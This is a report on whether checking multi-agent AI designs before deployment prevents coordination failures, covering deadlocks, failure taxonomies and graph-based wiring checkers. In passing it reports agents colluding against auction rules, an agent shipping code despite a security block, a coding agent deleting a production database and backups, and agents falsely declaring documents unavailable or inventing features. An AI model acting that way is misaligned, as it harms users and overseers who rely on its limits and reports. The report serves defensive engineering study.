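# Can verifying a multi-agent design before deployment prevent coordination failures?

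## What is a multi-agent design, and what can be verified before it is deployed?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work together on one task. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. The agent calls a tool, such as a web search or a compiler, reads the result and decides what to do next. It may also exchange messages with other agents. The paper describes a common arrangement in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a question, starts several subagents (usually three to five at once) and waits for their results. On Anthropic's internal research test, this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2%. Multi-agent systems also used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat.

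Adding agents also adds ways for their interactions to go wrong. Two agents can overwrite each other's work, wait for each other forever, or hand a task back and forth without end, even if each does its own step acceptably. These coordination failures are common enough that researchers have begun to count and classify them. Some are already present in the plan for how the agents connect, before any agent has run.

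### Writing a design down

The core of a multi-agent design is its topology, meaning which agents, tools and shared resources the system has, and which of them may pass messages or control to which. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the topology as a triple (A, R, C), where A is a finite set of agents, R a set of shared resources such as locks, and C a set of message channels. Each channel is a queue from one agent to another, with a fixed list of the kinds of message it may carry. A full design also specifies what each agent does and in what order, and this behaviour can make the system lock up even when the topology has no faults.

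Developers usually build with a framework, a software library for connecting agents, and rarely write triples. Several frameworks express the topology as a graph. In LangChain's framework LangGraph, a graph consists of state, nodes and edges, according to the *Graph API* documentation. The state is a set of shared variables, named pieces of data that several agents read or write. Nodes are functions that do the work, often by calling a model. Edges determine which node runs next, and a conditional edge does so based on the state, which lets the graph branch or loop. Each shared variable has a rule for merging updates. By default, a new value replaces the old one, so one agent can erase another's results if the developer forgets that default.

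Microsoft's AutoGen works similarly. In Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)* guide, each node is an agent and the edges are the allowed execution paths. In one example, a writer's draft goes to two editors at once and then to a final reviewer, who combines their edits. According to the guide, the graph controls the order in which agents act, but not which messages they receive. By default every agent gets every message, so the edges do not show which information each agent has. AutoGen now gets fixes but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, and its successor still uses a graph.

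Some multi-agent systems have no graph to inspect before they run. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, distinguishes arrangements by what determines the next step. With ordinary subagents, the model decides turn by turn what to start next, so the topology forms only during the run. In a "dynamic workflow", the model first writes a script containing the loops and branches, which a person can read before approving the run. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, these scripts can start tens to hundreds of subagents.

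### A planner, two coders and a reviewer

Suppose a small software team has four agents. A planner splits a feature request into two pieces and sends one to coder A and the other to coder B. To finish a piece, a coder needs the shared code repository and a test server, each of which only one agent may use at a time. Each has a lock that an agent must take before using it, and if another agent holds the lock, the agent waits. Once the tests pass, the coder releases both locks and sends its work to a reviewer, who approves it or sends it back with comments. Xia and colleagues would count four agents, two locks and six message channels in this design: two channels from the planner to the coders, two from the coders to the reviewer, and two from the reviewer back to the coders. Their 48 test tasks have between 6 and 33 such elements, so this team, with 12, is on the small side.

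Suppose that coder A takes the repository lock first and the test-server lock second, while coder B does it the other way round. Either order is sensible on its own. But the following can happen:

1. Coder A takes the repository lock.
2. Coder B takes the test-server lock.
3. Coder A asks for the test-server lock, and waits.
4. Coder B asks for the repository lock, and waits.

Neither coder will release the lock it holds, so the reviewer waits for work that never arrives and the team stops. This is a deadlock, a state in which agents wait for each other and none can proceed. Whether it occurs depends on the interleaving, the order in which the steps of agents working at the same time occur. If coder A gets both locks before coder B asks for either, there is no deadlock. The locks stop the coders from overwriting each other, as intended, but Xia and colleagues observe that adding locks to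 a design often replaces one kind of failure with another.

The standard fix is to make every agent take the locks in the same order. If both coders must start with the repository, coder B waits without holding a lock, and coder A can finish. *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents compete for shared resources, suggests that deadlock depends much more on such rules than on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90.0% of runs under the default rules, and in none when the agents exchanged three rounds of messages before committing. With only one round, the rate was still 86.7%.

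Another weakness of the team is that nothing limits how often the reviewer may send work back. If the reviewer and coder B disagree about naming style, they can pass the same piece back and forth indefinitely. This is called a livelock, in which the agents keep working but never get closer to completing the task.

### Three moments of checking

A design check examines the written design, if there is one, before any code exists. The two lock orders are already visible at this stage if the design records them, which a diagram of boxes and arrows would not do.

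Later a developer writes the code that connects the agents, and a wiring check examines that code without running it. The developer can introduce new faults at this stage. If they forget the edge from the reviewer back to coder B, for example, B's rejected work goes nowhere, even if the design was sound. Frameworks catch some of these faults automatically. LangGraph looks for orphaned nodes when it compiles a graph. According to Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution*, the successor to AutoGen checks that connected steps agree on message types, that every step can be reached from the start, and that no edge is duplicated. The checks listed there don't cover locks. In *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026) compared what ten agent platforms check before deployment and found that none covered all three of the areas they considered: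 the fit between inputs and outputs, the expected behaviour of agents, and coordination between agents.

Pre-deployment verification consists of design checks and wiring checks. Once the system is running, a runtime monitor can catch problems that did not exist earlier, such as coder B ignoring its instructions and taking the test server first. A monitor is a program that watches the agents and reports or blocks actions that break a rule. Monitors are useful even when the design language rules out deadlock. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents such a language and still proposes monitors at the boundary of the language models, whose behaviour it treats as impossible to verify.

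*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts 38 studies by when a check takes place. Fifteen check before execution, eight during it and six afterwards, when it is too late to prevent a failure but still possible to learn from it. The other nine aren't tied to a particular time. Most of the fifteen need a finite workflow graph fixed in advance, which limits the designs they can check. If the planner can start as many coders as a request seems to need, as LangGraph allows, no one can draw the full graph before the request comes in. It may still be possible to check a script or workflow that a model has just written before it runs, but by then the system has already been deployed.

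### Safety, liveness and testing

A check needs a rule to check against. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided such rules into safety properties and liveness properties. In the plain wording of Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), a safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property that something good eventually does happen. They write □ for "now and forever" and ◇ for "now or sometime in the future". For the coding team, one rule of each type would be:

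- Safety: □ ¬(coder A holds the repository lock ∧ coder B holds the repository lock)
- Liveness: □ (coder B submits a piece → ◇ the reviewer approves it)

Freedom from deadlock is a safety property because it requires that the team never enter a state in which no agent can move. Freedom from livelock is a liveness property. The two properties differ in what it takes to prove that a design violates them. The four steps listed earlier are enough to prove that the team can deadlock, but no finite record can prove that the reviewer will never approve a piece, because the reviewer might still approve it after the last recorded rejection.

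Liveness is also harder to establish. Many programs meet their liveness requirements only under an assumption of fairness, meaning that every process gets its chance to make progress. Safety properties need no such assumption, as Owicki and Lamport note. With language models, fairness is not enough, because the reviewer may reject every time it gets a turn. Xia and colleagues therefore leave liveness out. In their view, letting a reviewer reject indefinitely can be valid business logic, and requiring guaranteed termination would rule out correct designs.

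Designers can partly address this by setting a limit. LangGraph stops a run with an error once it exceeds a set number of steps, 10,007 by default in recent versions. The designer of the coding team could allow three rejections and then call in a person. "The reviewer never rejects a piece more than three times" is a safety property that a checker can verify. It is a weaker guarantee, though, because it ensures that the loop ends but not that the code is good.

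Verifying a system means reasoning about every run that its description allows, whereas testing covers only the runs actually carried out. Lamport wrote that the number of possible execution sequences "makes exhaustive testing impossible". For example, two agents that take ten steps each, without ever waiting for each other, can interleave those steps in 184,756 ways. For three agents the number is above five trillion, and for four it is roughly 5 × 10²¹. Because many of these orders pass through the same states, model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps like the four that led the coders into deadlock.

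In the notation that Xia and colleagues use, the designer writes the reviewer's decision as an either/or. The search follows both branches under every interleaving, even if the real language model would almost always take the same one, so nobody has to predict its choice. If the search finds no violation, no sequence the description allows can break the rule, within set limits on things like queue length. This result does not cover the quality of the approved code, or a reviewer that does something outside the two options, such as editing the repository.

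### The argument for checking early

Proponents of early checks point out that each test exercises only one path and one interleaving. The coding team deadlocks only if one coder takes its first lock after the other has taken its first but before it takes its second. Suppose this happens in one run out of a hundred. Fifty test runs would then have about a 60% chance of missing the deadlock, and a team that runs a thousand times a week would stall about ten times a week. Xia and colleagues write that a protocol "can succeed in every observed run yet stall under an untested interleaving". Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentproof* that guards that act during a run have the same limitation, because they detect a fault only when a run reaches it.

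Some actions cannot be undone, such as the misconfigured deployment and unauthorised payment that Dantas and colleagues give as examples. Checking a whole plan beforehand is appealing because one can still reject it. Trying to recover afterwards can even add to the damage. When LangGraph resumes after an interruption, it reruns the affected node from the beginning, including any side effects that came before the pause, so a coder that had already sent its changes to the repository may send them twice. These risks matter less for a team that works on a copy of the repository, and can throw a bad run away, than for one with permission to deploy to customers.

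Faults can also be easier to fix before deployment. In the design, fixing the deadlock only requires swapping two lines in coder B's instructions. In a live system, the same change has to reach agents that may be halfway through a task. Anthropic describes running old and new versions side by side and shifting traffic gradually to avoid disrupting those agents. Flandre and colleagues want to find faults before anyone builds a flawed workflow, which relies on the old claim from software engineering that late fixes take more work. They also concede that current tools let developers put workflows together quickly, which weakens the argument somewhat, at least for systems that are not yet live.

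Opponents of verifying designs before deployment argue that the important failures come from the models' behaviour, which no design diagram shows. Anthropic's experience gives this view some support. Small changes to its lead agent unpredictably altered how subagents behaved, and runs from identical starting points took different paths.

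## How do multi-agent systems fail, and how many of those failures are visible in the design?

The strength of that objection depends on which failures happen and how often. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the best-known count in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did during a run, and derived 14 failure modes from them. They call the list the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

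### Building a list of failures

The traces come from seven open-source systems. MetaGPT, ChatDev and HyperAgent imitate software teams, with agents in roles such as planner, programmer and tester. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one everyday service, such as Gmail or Spotify. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants. AG2, which grew out of AutoGen, is a library for building agent teams. The tasks were programming, maths and general assistance.

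Six experts first read 150 traces from five of these systems without a predefined list of failure types. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours annotating them. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 of the traces in rounds of five, revising the definitions after each round wherever they disagreed. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but it is based on few traces and on annotators who had just spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that were not used to build the list of failure types.

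OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces. Measured against the experts, its recall was 0.77, so it found about three-quarters of the failures they had found. Its precision was 0.83, so about one label in six was wrong.

Cemri and colleagues divide the 14 failure modes into three categories: system design issues (44% of labelled failures), inter-agent misalignment (32%) and task verification (24%). One run can contain several failures, so these aren't percentages of runs.

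The percentages also reflect the mix of systems and models in the runs. MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2 account for 83% of the traces. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, the newest of which came out in early 2025. All are now old, and CodeLlama-7B was weak even then. Over 200 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, it averaged almost seven failure modes per run, while Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.5 in the same two systems. The percentages depend heavily on the models, so there is little reason to expect them to hold for current ones.

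### The 41 to 87 percent figure

Cemri and colleagues also report failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for the systems they studied. Others often cite this range as a fact about deployed products. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) opens by stating that such systems "fail in production at rates between 41% and 87%". *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) repeats the range and calls the tested systems "the production frameworks".

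The claim about production is wrong because the figures come from benchmark runs with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmarks differed between systems, so Cemri and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable. A failure here means that a system did not complete a test task, which can happen on a hard task even if the agents coordinate well. The range of failure rates also depends on the choice of tests. In another trial in the same paper, AG2 got only about 15% of a set of maths exercises wrong.

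Some failures in production would not show up in a benchmark score. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers incidents in a live agent system that did not visibly fail any task and that people discovered hours to months later. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives percentages for its own traces that match MAST's almost to the decimal, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

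### Which failures could someone see in the design?

The 44% of failures under "system design issues" is not the share that a design check could find. The category includes agents that disregard the task, which Cemri and colleagues attribute to a flawed design, a poor prompt from the user or the limits of the model, and only the first of these would show up in a design check. The category also leaves out some failures that a check could find, such as a missing reviewer, which is obvious from any diagram but counts under task verification.

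The table below therefore sorts the failure modes by whether someone could find the fault by reading a full written design, without running the system. The percentages come from MAST, but the sorting is this report's, and some placements are debatable.

| Failure mode | Share of failures | Visible in the design? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Yes | A loop has no exit or limit |
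| Premature termination | 6.2% | Yes | A path reaches the end without a required approval |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | Partly | Unlimited loops between agents are visible, but not an agent repeating a search within its own step |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Partly | The design shows whether a reviewer exists, but not how thorough it is |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Partly | There may be no channel for questions, or the agent may not use it |
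| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Partly | The design specifies what agents store, but not what a model drops from a long history |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | Partly | Permissions can rule out some actions, and the rest depends on obedience |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | Partly | A message format can require a field, but can't ensure that its content is useful |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | No | The agent reasons one way and acts another |
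| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | No | The agent disregards a stated requirement |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | No | A reviewer exists but approves bad work |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | No | The agent drifts to a different problem |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | No | The agent starts over without cause |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | No | The message arrives and has no effect |

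Of the failures that MAST records, 18.6% belong to modes that are visible in the design, about 36% to modes that are partly visible, and about 46% to modes that depend on the model's behaviour. A design check could therefore have caught at most about 54% of these failures.

One AG2 trace contains a fault that is clearly visible in the design. The assistant correctly replied that a maths problem lacked the information needed to solve it, but the other agent kept telling it to continue. The original instructions gave the assistant no way to report that a problem was unsolvable, so the conversation had no proper exit. A later version of the prompt added one. An AppWorld trace shows why some failure modes are only partly visible in the design. The agents could ask each other for clarification, but one used a password where it needed an access token and never asked.

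The 54% is a rough upper limit because it counts the partly visible modes in full, although a design check would catch only some of those failures. ChatDev, for example, has both a reviewer and a tester, so a design check would have found nothing missing. It still produced a chess program that passed superficial checks but contained bugs, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. Step repetition is the largest of the partly visible modes, and if most repetition happens inside a single agent's step, the limit falls to about 39%.

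Even the failure most visible in the design, not recognising when to stop, depends partly on the model. With Qwen2.5-Coder, agents failed this way in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. With CodeLlama, they did so in 76 of 100 MetaGPT runs.

Cemri and colleagues found that successful runs also contain failures, especially poor verification, so some of the faults that a design check finds would not have caused the task to fail.

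On the other hand, the limit may be too low for teams that share resources. None of MAST's 14 failure modes is a deadlock, probably because agents in most of the systems studied pass work along in turn and don't compete for locks. But a deadlock can be entirely visible in the design, as it is with the two coders who take their locks in opposite orders.

MAST also leaves out much of what breaks in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) collected 1,196 failures from bug reports and code changes in 229 GitHub projects, and 63% were of types that MAST does not include. The failures clustered around tools, infrastructure and APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other. A design cannot show that an outside service has just changed its API. Many of these failures involve single agents, and developers only report what they notice, so this collection does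 not give a failure rate for deployed teams either.

Some of the less visible modes are easier to catch in the messages agents send. *Maat* (2026) checks for required fields to detect information withholding, and checks that details stay consistent across handoffs to detect ignored input. A designer can plan such checks in advance, but they only work on real messages. How often agents ignore each other varies with the setup. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), where one model consults a stronger one, ignored advice was a prominent failure on coding tasks if the weaker model didn't choose when to consult. It was much less common on another benchmark.

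### Changing the prompts and the topology

Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve two of the systems. In AG2, a student agent and an assistant that could run Python code worked on 200 maths exercises. One change gave them a clearer prompt with a section on verifying the answer. Another replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

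In ChatDev, the changed prompts let only senior roles end a discussion and told the tester to look for edge cases. The changed topology turned a one-way sequence into a loop, which ended when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied all reviews or when the loop reached a maximum number of rounds. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version | AG2 with GPT-4, maths | AG2 with GPT-4o, maths | ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval coding test |
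|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 | 84.25 | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| Changed prompts | 89.75 | 89.00 | 34.4 | 90.3 |
| Changed topology | 85.50 | 88.83 | 40.6 | 91.5 |

ChatDev's new topology produced the largest gain, 15.6 percentage points. The test had only 32 tasks, so the number of working programs rose from 8 to 13, and most tasks still failed. The topology's loop gave the agents more attempts at each program, which may explain part of the gain. AG2's new topology made a significant difference with GPT-4o (p = 0.03) but not with GPT-4 (p = 0.4).

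Cemri and colleagues conclude from the number of failures of each type that changing the topology works better than changing the prompts in both ChatDev and AG2. The success rates support this for ChatDev but not for AG2, where the new prompts did better with GPT-4 and about equally well with GPT-4o. The changes came after people had read the traces of failed runs, so the trials are evidence that the design matters, but not that anyone would have spotted these faults beforehand. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov make the related criticism that a developer cannot infer from a design and MAST alone which of the 14 modes the system is most likely to show.

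*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit from rearranging the team. It studied 3,211 failed debates, in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, nor did adding a hierarchy or explicit roles. But letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

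The agents had trouble correcting errors in 94.9% of the failed debates, for instance by dropping a right answer or ignoring a correction, compared with only 37% of a sample of successful debates. A reviewer can easily see from a design whether the agents can retrieve documents, but not whether one of them will give in to a mistaken majority. The debates were between open-weight models, some quite small, so the results may not carry over to stronger models or to teams that divide up the work.

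### Agents that work for different owners

In the systems discussed so far, all the agents worked for the same person or organisation, but agents increasingly deal with agents that represent someone else, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs of this kind with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent had an isolated workspace with private documents, credentials and instructions, and could reach the others only through messages. The 488 scenarios ranged from cooperative legal work, where different agents held the documents for one memo, to contract negotiations between opponents.

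From these runs they derived 20 failure modes and matched each to the nearest one in MAST. Seven have no counterpart:

- **Wording-driven discovery:** an agent contacts another only if the task mentions what the other one holds, even though a directory lists it.
- **Undiscovered capability:** an agent wrongly concludes that it cannot do something. One reported having no web access because its browsing tool was blocked, although it could have fetched pages from the command line.
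- **Confident false missing:** an agent declares a document unavailable without contacting the listed agent that has it.
- **Inconsistent cross-party record:** the two sides file records that disagree where they have to match.
- **Lineage discontinuity:** nobody can trace a filed action back to the instruction that authorised it.
- **Collusion against the mechanism:** agents work together to defeat the rules, for example buyers who agree on which of them will bid. This happened only when the prompt encouraged it, and some models refused even then.
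- **Temporal-validity failure:** an agent acts on an approval or policy that is not in force at that time, such as one that has lapsed.

Inconsistent records, lost lineage and lapsed approvals look like gaps in the rules of the exchange. A protocol could make both sides compare terms before filing, attach the authorisation to every action and check its date. A design check could test whether the protocol includes those rules. The other four failure modes depend mainly on what an agent believes or chooses to do. Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims only about which failures occur, not how often, so we can't add up percentages as we can for MAST.

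They also consider three of MAST's modes absent when each agent keeps its own context: step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset. This is doubtful for step repetition, because in some of their own scenarios agents kept sending each other inquiries and never submitted any work, which is a livelock by the definition used here.

Several failures that do have a counterpart in MAST are also visible in the design. In one software release, a security agent filed a decision to block, but the release agent shipped the code anyway. The protocol did not enforce the block. In the coding team, the equivalent would be coder B being able to merge its work after the reviewer rejects it. "No release while a block stands" is a safety property, and a checker could find a path that violates it.

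Another common failure was filing the final result before a contacted agent had replied, which happened more often in larger teams. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that current agent communication protocols provide no way to distinguish a request still in progress from a deadlock.

The clearest evidence for design checks is that, across all the runs, agents went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim only where the protocol required it. In one scenario, an automatic comparison rejected a faulty AI model, and the release went ahead only after a corrected version had passed. If this pattern holds more widely, even recent models will usually skip verification unless the design includes it as a step.

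When a system's agents belong to two owners, each owner knows only its own agents' instructions, tools and permissions, and may have good reasons to keep them secret. The owners can check the shared protocol together, but neither can examine the whole system before it runs.

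## Which faults can be found by inspecting how the agents are wired?

When one developer controls the whole system, the connections between its agents are in the source code, where a program can read them. Most wiring checks turn that code into a graph and search the graph. Agentproof, Xavier and colleagues' checker, does this for four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK).

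### Searching the graph

Extracting the graph takes some effort because each framework describes connections differently. A LangGraph program defines its nodes and edges explicitly. In CrewAI, the developer lists tasks, and the connections follow from their order or from a manager that assigns them. The agents in an AutoGen team may take turns, which makes the graph a ring. Google's ADK nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops, so Agentproof has to flatten the nesting. In every case, the result is a graph whose nodes have labels such as tool, language model, router or human, and whose edges have labels such as conditional or parallel.

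Suppose the developer of the coding team writes these edges, where "start" and "end" are markers that the framework supplies:

- start → planner
- planner → coder A and coder B
- coder A → reviewer
- coder B → reviewer
- reviewer → coder A and coder B

The developer added edges that return rejected work from the reviewer to the coders but forgot the edge from the reviewer to the end. Agentproof searches forward from the start and reaches the planner, then both coders, then the reviewer, whose edges lead only back to the coders. The search stops after five nodes without finding the end, so no run of this team can finish.

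A simpler check looks for dead ends, which are nodes other than the end that have no outgoing edge. It would miss this fault, because every node in the review loop has an outgoing edge. It does catch the mistake in an example from Xavier and colleagues, where a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails and forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails still go out, but the others silently stop after drafting.

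The forward search misses faults that trap only part of a team. Suppose each coder has its own reviewer, and only reviewer A has an edge to the end. The forward search reaches the end through reviewer A, so it reports no fault. Agentproof then searches backward from the end, following every edge in reverse, and finds reviewer A, coder A, the planner and the start. It doesn't find coder B or reviewer B, which the forward search did reach, so work that arrives at either of them can never get to the end. A graph passes if Reach(start) ⊆ RevReach(end), where Reach is the set of nodes the forward search finds and RevReach is the set the backward search finds.

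Both searches are fast because they visit each node and edge at most once. Running all of Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

The developer can repair the coding team by adding a conditional edge from the reviewer to the end, which the team follows once the reviewer approves the work. The graph then passes both searches, but the reviewer could still reject work forever, because the searches check only that a path to the end exists.

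The idea behind these searches comes from research on business processes. In the 1990s Wil van der Aalst modelled processes such as insurance claims as workflow nets, in which tokens mark where the work is. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three conditions that make a workflow net sound. Every case must be able to complete, no work can still be in progress when a case ends, and there must be no dead tasks, which are tasks that can never run.

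Proper completion is harder to check than the other two conditions because it depends on what happens in parallel. In the repaired team, the reviewer's approval of coder A's piece leads straight to the end, so the team could declare the feature finished while coder B is still working. Every node has a path to the end, and Agentproof's searches would find nothing wrong. A workflow net would reveal the fault because coder B's token would be left over.

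### Can work get around an approval step?

Many designs require a person to approve a risky action. To test whether the requirement holds on every path, Agentproof deletes all the human nodes from the graph and searches forward again. If the search still reaches the risky action, some path bypasses human approval.

Suppose the coding team gets a merge step, which puts code into the live product, and a person has to approve each merge. Work normally goes from the reviewer to the person and then to the merge step. Another developer later adds a direct edge from the reviewer to the merge step for small changes. The search deletes the human node and still finds the path start → planner → coder A → reviewer → merge. Agentproof returns this path as a witness, which serves the same purpose as a model checker's counterexample.

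The check treats every branch as possible, which can cause false alarms. For example, suppose the direct edge has a condition that allows only work a person approved in an earlier round. No run can then avoid approval, but the check ignores the condition and reports a fault. Xavier and colleagues accept false alarms because the alternative is to miss real faults. They haven't measured how often false alarms happen.

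Agentproof also has to identify which nodes are human. For LangGraph, it looks for the word "human" in the node's name, so it would classify a step called "legal sign-off" as a language model and report that an approval is missing when it isn't. A design can also pass the check without anyone approving the final code. If another agent tidies the code between the person's approval and the merge, every path still goes through a human node.

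### Rules about the order of events

Some rules depend on what has already happened in a run, which a plain graph search doesn't keep track of. Suppose the coding team must run its tests after each merge and before the next one, so that it can trace any breakage to a single change. Agentproof's rule language expresses this as `merge -> F test`, where F stands for "at some time in the future". The checker translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states that changes state when certain events occur:

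| Current state | Next state after a merge | Next state after a test |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Waiting | Idle |
| Waiting | Violated | Idle |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

Agentproof then combines the automaton with the graph. It searches through pairs, each consisting of a node and a state of the automaton. Suppose the merge step has an edge to the tests and another edge straight back to the reviewer, for when a second piece is ready. The search finds this path:

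1. (start, idle)
2. (planner, idle)
3. (coder A, idle)
4. (reviewer, idle)
5. (merge, waiting)
6. (reviewer, waiting)
7. (merge, violated)

The plain graph has only one merge node, but the node-state pairs distinguish a merge after testing from a merge while tests are still due. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of states, so the search stays small. In Xavier and colleagues' trials, the search never exceeded 24 pairs.

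The automaton enters the violated state only if a second merge happens before a test. If the merge step leads directly to the end, the team can merge once and never test, and the search finishes in the waiting state without reporting a fault. The rule as defined is therefore weaker than "every merge is followed by a test".

Writing the right rule can also be difficult. One of the 15 example policies, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, is meant to ensure that deployments are approved. It requires approval after the deployment, but most people would want it before. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that their language has no operators for referring to past events. Deleting the approval nodes and searching again is a better test for this kind of rule.

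Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and which included known mistakes. The checks found structural defects in five workflows. Ten lacked a human node that the policy required, although some of those did low-risk work that arguably didn't need one. The combined search also found a path on which an email draft skipped human review, which ten random simulated runs of that workflow had missed. The trial shows that the method detects the mistakes it targets, but not how often developers make them.

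### The bugs that developers report

Chen and colleagues collected 861 bug reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how a developer had wired the steps together. They then built APSIS, which checks the wiring for such bugs across frameworks.

About a quarter of the 783 bugs were structural, meaning they are visible from the connections alone. The rest were behavioural, and finding them also requires knowing what a step needs, writes or is allowed to do. The structural share ranged from 16% in Microsoft's Agent Framework to 49% in Haystack, a framework for building pipelines.

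The table lists the six categories of bug with an invented example of each from the coding team. The last two columns give the share of test bugs that APSIS found with its structural patterns alone and with all its patterns.

| Category | Example in the coding team | Structure alone | All patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | The review loop has no exit | 24% | 81% |
| Broken data handoffs | A coder sends a link where the reviewer expects code | 79% | 84% |
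| Misrouted dispatch | The planner sends work to a node whose name is misspelled | 64% | 88% |
| Corrupted shared state | Both coders write to the same test report, and one result disappears | 31% | 81% |
| Unwired subflows | The tests run as a nested workflow that never receives the code | 77% | 85% |
| Role and interrupt violations | The planner, which should only assign work, can edit the repository | 78% | 89% |

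The 783 bugs, out of 861, are evidence of which wiring faults developers run into, but they don't show that a wiring check could find nine-tenths of all agent failures. Chen and colleagues kept a report only if the bug left a trace in the code that distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one. They left out faults in the configuration, the environment or the quality of the model's answers. These criteria would exclude many of the failures that Li, Bahsoon and Chen collected, because the wiring may be sound when a tool or an outside service breaks.

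The incidents that Chen and colleagues use to show that workflow bugs cause harm are also weaker evidence than they appear. In one, the coding agent Devin supposedly lacked a stopping condition and looped for over a day. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) ran the test. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, their report, describes a single agent trying to put several applications into one deployment on a hosting service that doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day trying different approaches and invented features that didn't exist. A time limit would have stopped it sooner, but the report mentions no wiring fault, and the underlying problem was that the model didn't recognise that the task was impossible.

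In another incident, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups for PocketOS, a rental management platform. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Chen and colleagues blame a credential that granted too much access and the lack of a human confirmation step. A check for missing approvals addresses that kind of gap, but this wasn't a coordination failure because the agent was again acting alone.

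The closest match to a runaway loop between agents is Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, but this second-hand account of an unnamed team's $47,000 bill is too unreliable to count as evidence. The weekly costs it lists add up to less than $26,000, and they cover four weeks although the loop supposedly ran for eleven days.

### When two agents write to the same variable

The lost test report in the table shows how a behavioural check works. APSIS first translates a workflow into a common format that records the steps, the connections and the shared variables. It also records details that a plain graph leaves out, such as whether an input is mandatory and how a variable merges updates. Each bug pattern is a logical rule over these facts. Slightly simplified, the rule for a lost update is:

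fault(c) ⇐ lastValueWins(c) ∧ writes(u, c) ∧ writes(v, c) ∧ u ≠ v ∧ ¬reaches(u, v) ∧ ¬reaches(v, u)

Here c is a shared variable, and u and v are steps. The rule reports a fault in c if a new value overwrites the old one, two different steps u and v write to c, and no path leads from either step to the other. The last condition is meant to identify steps that can run at the same time.

Suppose coders A and B each save their results in a variable called `test_report`, then pass their work to the reviewer, whose only edge leads to the end. The developer hasn't specified a merge rule for `test_report`, so the last value written replaces the earlier one. Both coders write to it and neither can reach the other, so all the conditions hold, and APSIS identifies `test_report` as the source of the fault. Adding a rule that appends each new result to a list removes the fault without changing the graph,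 which is why Chen and colleagues class it as behavioural.

They found this bug in an example that ships with NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit. The example splits a batch of documents among parallel steps that all write to one list of summaries, but the list had no merge rule. The code compiled without errors and failed only on batches large enough for several steps to run at once. Then either one summary replaced another or the program stopped with an error. The maintainers fixed it by adding a merge rule.

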